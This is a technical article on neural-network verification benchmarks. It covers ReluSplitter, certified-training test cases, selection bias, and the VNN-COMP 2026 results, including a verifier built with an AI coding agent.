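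The effect on a verifier can be worked out with the sloping-line rule from the first section. That rule gives ReLU(x − 2) ≤ (x − 1)/2. A valid lower bound for the other neuron is ReLU(2 − x) ≥ (2 − x)/2. The verifier's upper bound for the whole expression is then

2 + (x − 1)/2 − (2 − x)/2 = x + 0.5,

whereas for the original neuron it was exactly x. If the property leaves a margin of less than 0.5, the verifier now has to split at x = 2 to recover the exact value.

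The construction in the paper has one more part. If z is the value entering the original ReLU and τ is a number inside the range of z, the simplest version is

ReLU(z) = ReLU(τ + ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z)).

The outer ReLU makes the formula correct for negative z too. It also adds a layer to the network, so ReluSplitter inserts neurons that pass the other values through unchanged. In a convolutional layer, it has to use a single τ for a whole filter, and it picks the value that makes the most outputs unstable.

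In Li and Nguyen's worked example, splitting one neuron raises the number of unstable neurons from two to four and the number of phase combinations from 2² to 2⁴. Half of the 16 combinations are practically impossible because the two new neurons are in opposite phases except at the switching point, but a verifier still has to determine this.

The original and rewritten networks are equivalent, so they must have the same verdict, but rewriting doesn't establish a verdict that was previously unknown. The equivalence also holds only in exact arithmetic, though Li and Nguyen saw no verifier give contradictory verdicts on the two versions of an instance.

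### How much slower the verifiers became

Li and Nguyen took 350 instances that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes from four VNN-COMP benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. They tripled the time limit for the rewritten versions. Larger networks can take longer to verify simply because of their size, so they also built a control of the same size in which the added neurons stay stable. The control might, for example, replace ReLU(z) with ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z).

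The table gives the extra running time as a multiple of the original time, so 0 means no change and 1 means twice as long.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Mean | Median | Largest | Mean for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 | 0.25 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.85 | 0.19 | 5.72 | 0.13 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 0.41 | 0.15 | 3.91 | 0.10 |
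| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Marabou | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 | −0.23 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 | 0.58 |
| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | α,β-CROWN | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 | 0.12 |
| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | NeuralSAT | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 | 0.11 |
| SRI ResNet (CIFAR-10) | α,β-CROWN | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 | 3.05 |
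| SRI ResNet (CIFAR-10) | NeuralSAT | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 | 0.07 |

The means are misleading on their own. On the MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN took over 12 times as long on average, but the median instance took only 10 percent longer. A few instances with very large slowdowns account for the difference. Li and Nguyen explain that many of the originals were trivial, so the verifier spent most of its running time on them starting up and reading files. Size alone caused little delay, except for α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet, where the control showed about half of the average slowdown.

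The time limit hides some of the effect. On Oval21 and SRI ResNet, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 rewritten instances, and only seven of them became solvable with a 20-minute limit. On MNIST, all four verifiers solved the 41 original instances. After rewriting, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, while nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. Nguyen also helps develop NeuralSAT, but the method does not consistently favour it, since NeuralSAT timed out on many Oval21 instances that α,β-CROWN solved.

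The rewritten networks also exposed faults. nnenum sometimes crashed on them after solving both the original and the control, which suggests a bug.

ReluSplitter became a VNN-COMP benchmark in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues list ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers as its seeds. By 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, so the benchmark no longer separated the top two tools. The other tools solved between 33 (n2v) and 108 (NeuralSAT and ACT). The organisers could generate harder versions by splitting more neurons. However, each split creates two neurons whose weights are proportional with opposite signs, so a developer could defeat the method with a short program that finds and merges these pairs.

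### Challenging Certified Training: hard cases from ordinary use

Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, new in 2026, uses problems that were already hard. Certified training aims to produce classifiers whose robustness a verifier can prove. Kaulen trained six such networks, four on CIFAR-10 and two on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The table extends the first section's α,β-CROWN timeout results to all six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

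| Dataset and radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 401 |
| All six | | | 2,994 of 60,000 |

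The timeouts alone used about 830 hours of computing. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because better networks are of limited use if nobody can prove their robustness in reasonable time.

Kaulen sorted the properties by α,β-CROWN's running time. From each network, he chose two that needed up to 10 seconds, two that needed 10 to 100, three that needed 100 to 1,000, and three that timed out. This gave 60 instances, 18 of them timeouts, whereas a random sample of 60 images would have contained about three timeouts.

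### When one verifier defines what is hard

Choosing problems by one program's running time can distort a comparison. Suppose verifiers A and B each solve 50 of 100 problems, with 25 in common. They perform equally well on the full set, but if a tester keeps only the 50 problems that A failed to solve, B solves 25 of them and A solves none.

Kaulen's sampling is also biased against α,β-CROWN, but much less strongly. α,β-CROWN still came first in the competition with 38 instances, ahead of Vibecheck with 33 and NeuralSAT with 20, so the selection is unlikely to explain its lead. Its 63 percent success rate does not show how often it succeeds on these networks in general. With the longer limit, it had reached a verdict on 95 percent of the properties.

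The risk is greater when developers select problems by the running times of competing verifiers. Hai Duong and colleagues introduced the verifier VeriStable in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024). They used GDVB to make 38 networks and paired each with 16 properties, which gave 608 problems. They then ran α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB on every problem for up to 200 seconds each and used the results to select 90 harder ones. This screening did not include VeriStable, so it did not favor problems that are unusually hard for VeriStable alone.

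Other benchmarks use a simple method as the filter. For example, the α,β-CROWN team removed from its image benchmarks the properties that basic CROWN could prove. α,β-CROWN loses some easy points this way, since it builds on CROWN, but removing these properties also hides the weakness of verifiers that would have failed on them. The filter partly explains why SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN, proved nothing on CIFAR-100, so its score of zero makes the original problem look harder than it was.

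The team also used CROWN when training the CIFAR-100 networks, which may give an advantage to verifiers that compute bounds in a similar way. The filter does not remove any such advantage.

### Does artificial difficulty predict useful performance?

Xu and colleagues argue that GDVB's problems stay realistic because they come from a real seed, unlike random logic formulas. They recommend starting from a challenging seed and varying as many relevant features as possible. Duong, Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who introduced NeuralSAT in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), argue that easy benchmarks encourage developers to add shortcuts, such as a quick attack or a single pass of bound propagation, and that a verifier can do well on them without much searching. To test the search algorithm itself, they used GDVB to build 60 hard CIFAR-10 problems. Li and Nguyen present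 ReluSplitter as a stress test that also helps developers find bugs and inefficiencies.

These are good reasons to use artificial problems, but a verifier's rank on them may not carry over to other networks. As a rough check, the table uses the 2026 results to show how many instances eight verifiers solved on the ReluSplitter benchmark and on two benchmarks of larger, unmodified image classifiers.

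| Verifier | ReluSplitter (120) | Challenging Certified Training (60) | CIFAR-100 (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 120 | 38 | 160 |
| Vibecheck | 120 | 33 | 158 |
| NeuralSAT | 108 | 20 | 137 |
| ACT | 108 | 0 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 94 | 16 | 119 |
| NNV | 57 | 3 | 105 |
| SuperSimple | 52 | 11 | 33 |
| n2v | 33 | 4 | 32 |

The same three programs lead throughout, so ReluSplitter results predict part of the order. ACT is the clear exception, since it tied with NeuralSAT on the rewritten networks but entered Challenging Certified Training and solved nothing. Most of the ReluSplitter seeds are much smaller networks, so a verifier that handles extra splits well may still struggle with larger networks.

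Kaulen uses problems that researchers already want to solve. This makes his benchmark the most directly useful to people who train robust networks, but less representative of networks in general. Certified training makes a network easier to verify but reduces its ordinary accuracy, and the better of the two TinyImageNet classifiers is wrong on 58 percent of unaltered test images.

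## VNN-COMP 2026: what the current shared test suite measures and leaves out

The VNN-COMP 2026 test suite has 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 instances, and its time limits add up to 147.5 hours per verifier. The regular track, which the participants chose by vote, contains 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The table groups these 24 benchmarks by purpose.

| Purpose of the networks | Benchmarks | Instances | Parameters per network |
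|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, detecting objects or generating images | 11 | 1,168 | tens of thousands to 138 million |
| Classifying sentences | 1 | 1,080 | about 4,000 |
| Aircraft maintenance, power grids, computer systems, malware detection | 4 | 475 | 4,000 to 37 million |
| Controlling aircraft and other moving systems | 4 | 338 | 275 to 203,000 |
| Artificial or rewritten networks for testing verifiers | 4 | 312 | 100 to 67 million |

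The sentence benchmark, safeNLP, contains 32 percent of the instances. But every benchmark has the same weight in the score, so safeNLP accounts for only one twenty-fourth of the available points, while the image benchmarks account for nearly half.

The time limits are a poor guide to difficulty. The aircraft taxiing benchmark LinearizeNN has the longest limit, 15 hours, yet nine verifiers solved all 60 instances. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, but Ladner and colleagues list 15 for this one and 11.5 for the power grid benchmark.

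### A large image network, a small text classifier and an industrial case

VGGNET-16, the largest network in the suite, takes 150,528 input values and classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the benchmark to encourage work on verifying bigger networks. Some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change, while others let every input value change.

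α,β-CROWN proved the first 15 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, and Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved the same 15. The last three took α,β-CROWN between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds. Vibecheck proved one of those, and no other verifier solved anything on this benchmark. A network with 138 million parameters can therefore be quick to verify for some properties and very slow for others.

safeNLP has a much smaller network but a more complicated origin. Marco Casadio and colleagues proposed it with two kinds of chatbot in mind, those that must admit to being machines and those that might give harmful medical advice. They took sentences that a chatbot should recognise, such as a user asking whether it is human, and generated variations of each. Some variations change characters or words, and the language model Vicuna rephrased whole sentences. Another existing model, Sentence-BERT, then turned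 each variation into a list of numbers called an embedding.

In the benchmark, an embedding has 30 numbers. The input set for each property is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all variations of one sentence. The property holds if a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs assigns every point in the box to the right class.

The verifier checks only this classifier, not Sentence-BERT. In two dimensions, for example, if two variations have the embeddings (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2), the box also contains (0.3, 0.4), which may not correspond to any sentence a user could type. A counterexample there is still valid under the competition's rules. A proof covers only the box, and a rephrasing that Casadio and colleagues did not generate may have an embedding outside it. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, but these totals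 don't separate counterexamples that correspond to real sentences from those that don't.

The aircraft maintenance benchmark from Collins Aerospace is closer to a real engineering problem. Its three convolutional networks read 400 to 800 sensor values, recorded over several time steps, and estimate how long a component will last. Collins Aerospace wants to show certification authorities that such networks have no unintended behaviour. One type of property limits how much the estimate may change when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5 to 40 percent. Another requires monotonicity, meaning that the estimate must move in the right direction when an input changes. Seven verifiers solved every instance.

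Small networks can also be hard to verify. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which concerns the stability of a flying robot, the network has 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. The next best verifier, NNV, found nine counterexamples but did not prove any properties.

### The standings

The maximum score in the regular track was 2,400, or 100 for each benchmark. In the table, a penalised answer is one that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample.

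| Verifier | Score | Instances solved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
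| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks and 94 percent of the instances overall. Of the 209 it did not solve, 207 are in the image benchmarks: 77 on vision transformers, 40 on CIFAR-100, 28 in the CORA team's benchmark and the other 62 spread over six more. The suite therefore has little room left to measure progress by the leading verifier on anything except images.

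David Shriver, who entered Agate alone, explains that most of its 955 penalties came from a last-minute bug in the code for writing out counterexamples, which made them invalid.

NeuralSAT received 94 penalties in 2026, 86 on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench. In 2025 it had five errors under the scoring without tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list the same revision of its code for 2025 and 2026, and the cause of the increase is unknown.

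NeuralSAT would have finished third without the penalties on safeNLP. It gave 963 correct answers on that benchmark, which would have earned 89.2 points if its other 86 answers had counted as unsolved. With the penalties, it earned no points there and finished 88.1 points behind PyRAT overall.

ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer properties hold, a doubtful result that lowered other verifiers' scores. It took about a second per property, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not prove in 100 seconds. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 on that benchmark instead of 61.5, and Vibecheck 90.2 instead of 55.5. The order of the first four would have stayed the same.

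An unsat answer may not be a proof, even if nobody refutes it. SobolBox's unsat answers are only confident guesses, but the organisers counted 204 of them as correct in the regular track, and SobolBox scored 100 on two benchmarks. A user who needs a guarantee cannot tell it apart from a sound verifier by its scores on those two benchmarks.

### How much of the suite is easy

SuperSimple, which tries a quick attack and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 46 percent of the regular-track instances on a machine with no graphics card. That figure makes the suite as a whole look easier than it is, because 823 of the 1,551 solved instances come from the safeNLP benchmark. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 728 of 2,293 instances, or 32 percent.

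Most of the easy instances have counterexamples. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. On the new Challenging Certified Training benchmark, both verifiers found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN completed 27 proofs and SuperSimple completed none. The main exception is SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and SuperSimple found none, because the benchmark's designers hid them from the kind of attack SuperSimple uses.

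The suite measures how well verifiers prove properties more than how well they refute them. For example, n2v came eighth although it found 1,045 counterexamples, 88 percent of α,β-CROWN's total. It completed 632 proofs, about a third as many as α,β-CROWN.

These figures also depend on how people selected the instances, since several image benchmarks leave out the properties that basic CROWN could prove.

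Kaulen also intended SuperSimple to show what a user can achieve without special knowledge or expensive hardware. Such a user would lose almost nothing on malware classification but would solve only half of the ACAS Xu benchmark.

### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

Vibecheck, which came second, is named after "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

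Vibecheck takes most of its methods from earlier verifiers. These include bound propagation, two ways of representing sets of possible values (zonotopes and star sets), mixed-integer programming, and α-CROWN's adjustable linear bounds. Vibecheck also has a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics cards, which its developers describe as "maybe new".

Vibecheck scored 100 on 15 of the 24 benchmarks and received no penalties. It finished 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN, which several universities have developed over many years. More than half of that gap comes from the traffic sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck solved 178 instances, one more than α,β-CROWN.

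With Eli Pregerson, Bak and Wehbe also entered nnenum, their laboratory's older verifier, which scored 489.3 points. nnenum ran without a graphics card and competed in only about half of the benchmarks, so the scores are not a clean comparison of people with AI. But some differences are large even on networks that both programs can read. Vibecheck solved all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, while nnenum solved 31. On the CORA team's benchmark, Vibecheck solved 152 and nnenum solved 22.

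This result may mean that shared tests have made a good verifier much easier to build. A newcomer can download thousands of problems in a common format, together with the verdicts and running times of earlier entrants. Several competing programs are open source. In 2026 the organisers also released their evaluation platform, so a team can run the benchmarks on its own server as often as it likes before submitting. These resources help any programmer, but especially a coding agent, which can run its program, compare the verdicts with known ones, and try again without waiting for a person.

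The other reading is that a program built against a public test may do well only on that test. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) gave 8 May as the planned deadline for new benchmarks and 30 June for the final versions of entrants' scripts. That schedule gave teams more than seven weeks to work on even the newest benchmarks, and some submitted as late as mid-July. Many of the other benchmarks had been public for years, except for the randomly drawn images or input ranges in some of them.

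Teams that write verifiers by hand also normally adapt them to the benchmarks. The NNV team says it tailors its approach to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate version of its code for the competition and tells users to use the main version for anything else. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, say they do no tuning.

Five benchmarks were new in 2026: Challenging Certified Training and the four that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Together they have 260 instances and offer a partial test.

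| Verifier | Solved in the regular track (of 3,373) | Solved in the five new benchmarks (of 260) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 238 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 220 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 155 |

Vibecheck's total is 98 percent of α,β-CROWN's in the regular track and 92 percent on the new benchmarks, while PyRAT's falls from 85 to 65 percent. If Vibecheck had only fitted years of old benchmarks, its total should have fallen much further. This favours the first reading, although Bak and Wehbe could see the new benchmarks before they submitted.

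A better test would be to run the 2026 programs, unchanged, on benchmarks proposed after those programs were finished. Ladner and colleagues give the exact code revision for nearly every entrant, including Vibecheck, so the organisers could do this in 2027. A sharp fall in one verifier's rank would suggest that its 2026 rank had depended on adapting to the suite.

Vibecheck's soundness is harder to establish. It gave the right answer on all 100 SAT ReLU instances, where the answers are known in advance, and nobody refuted any of its proofs in the regular track. But most of its 1,947 proofs are of properties that no one has independently confirmed. The competition applies the same check to every entrant, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. If AI agents make it easy to write large verifiers that no person has read closely, a small proof checker becomes more valuable.

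### Small transformers and no language models

The suite includes two vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's large language models. They have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about a two-thousandth as many as VGGNET-16. One has two layers and the other three, and they classify about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

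Part of the difficulty is a mechanism called attention. The network computes a set of weights from its input and uses them to average other values that also come from the input. It therefore multiplies quantities that vary together, which is hard to bound. For x between 0 and 1, for example, the product

x(1 − x)

is never more than 0.25. But each factor ranges from 0 to 1, so simple intervals give an upper bound of 1. A ReLU network only ever multiplies its values by fixed weights, so it does not have this problem.

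The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a number that the network computes from the current input, while batch normalisation uses constants fixed after training. The change makes the networks easier to verify but less like the transformers in common use.

The cGAN benchmark also includes networks with transformer components, and its networks have up to 68 million parameters. Each network generates an image of a car at a given distance and then estimates the distance from the image. But only five input values can vary, so a verifier can split the inputs as it does on ACAS Xu.

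No benchmark contains a language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNET-16 and over two million times as many as either vision transformer. At two bytes each, its parameters would fill 350 gigabytes of memory, and the best graphics card in the competition has 24 gigabytes, so the hardware alone rules out models of that size.

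Smaller language models would fit on the card, but researchers would still have to decide what to prove. Words are discrete, so numerical ranges describe changes in text badly, as safeNLP shows. Requirements on the output are also hard to specify. "The car's distance estimate is within one metre" is easy to write as an inequality, but nobody has a formula for "the answer contains no dangerous advice". A benchmark could use a narrower property, such as that replacing a word with a synonym never changes the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, but proving this would cover very little of what people use language models for.

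Researchers have started to work on larger transformers. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen from the group behind NeuralSAT, works towards enclosing the possible values inside large GPT models. NNV and n2v offer a weaker alternative based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses sampled inputs to estimate a range for the outputs. It scales better to large networks, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, so a rare, deliberately constructed input could still violate the property.

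### Why controllers have their own competition

VNN-COMP properties generally concern what a network computes from one set of inputs. When a network steers a car or an aircraft, each output changes the vehicle's position, which then becomes part of the next input. Engineers want to know whether the vehicle stays safe over a whole journey. Another competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for these closed-loop systems. That category compared four tools on 12 benchmarks in 2026, up from three tools on five problems in 2019.

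Applying an ordinary verifier at every time step is usually not enough. Suppose a vehicle is at position x, and a network computes the correction N(x) = −x/2. After one step, the new position is

x + N(x) = x/2,

so the vehicle gets closer to the centre each time. If x starts between −1 and 1, a perfect VNN-COMP verifier can prove that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But adding the two ranges gives a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. Every further step multiplies the range by 1.5, and after ten steps the calculation allows positions up to about 58. The vehicle is really within 0.001 of the centre.

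The verifier's range of corrections is correct, but the error arises because the range does not record which correction belongs to which position. Closed-loop tools must preserve that connection from step to step and model how the vehicle moves between corrections, often with differential equations. ONNX and VNN-LIB files do not describe this motion. CORA and NNV can analyse both kinds of problem, but VNN-COMP scores measure only how well a program handles the network.

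Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP avoid the long calculation by checking a condition on a single step. One of them, cersyve, combines a controller, a model of the system's motion and a safety certificate in one network. The certificate marks a set of states as safe. A verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety constraints and that every step from a marked state leads to a marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in the marked set can never leave it, however long it runs.

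LSNC-ReLU uses a similar idea to prove that a four-rotor drone is stable. The network includes a function of the drone's state that should keep decreasing as the drone settles. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers without support for trigonometric functions could take part. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and an engineer would still need to bound how far the real drone can depart from it.
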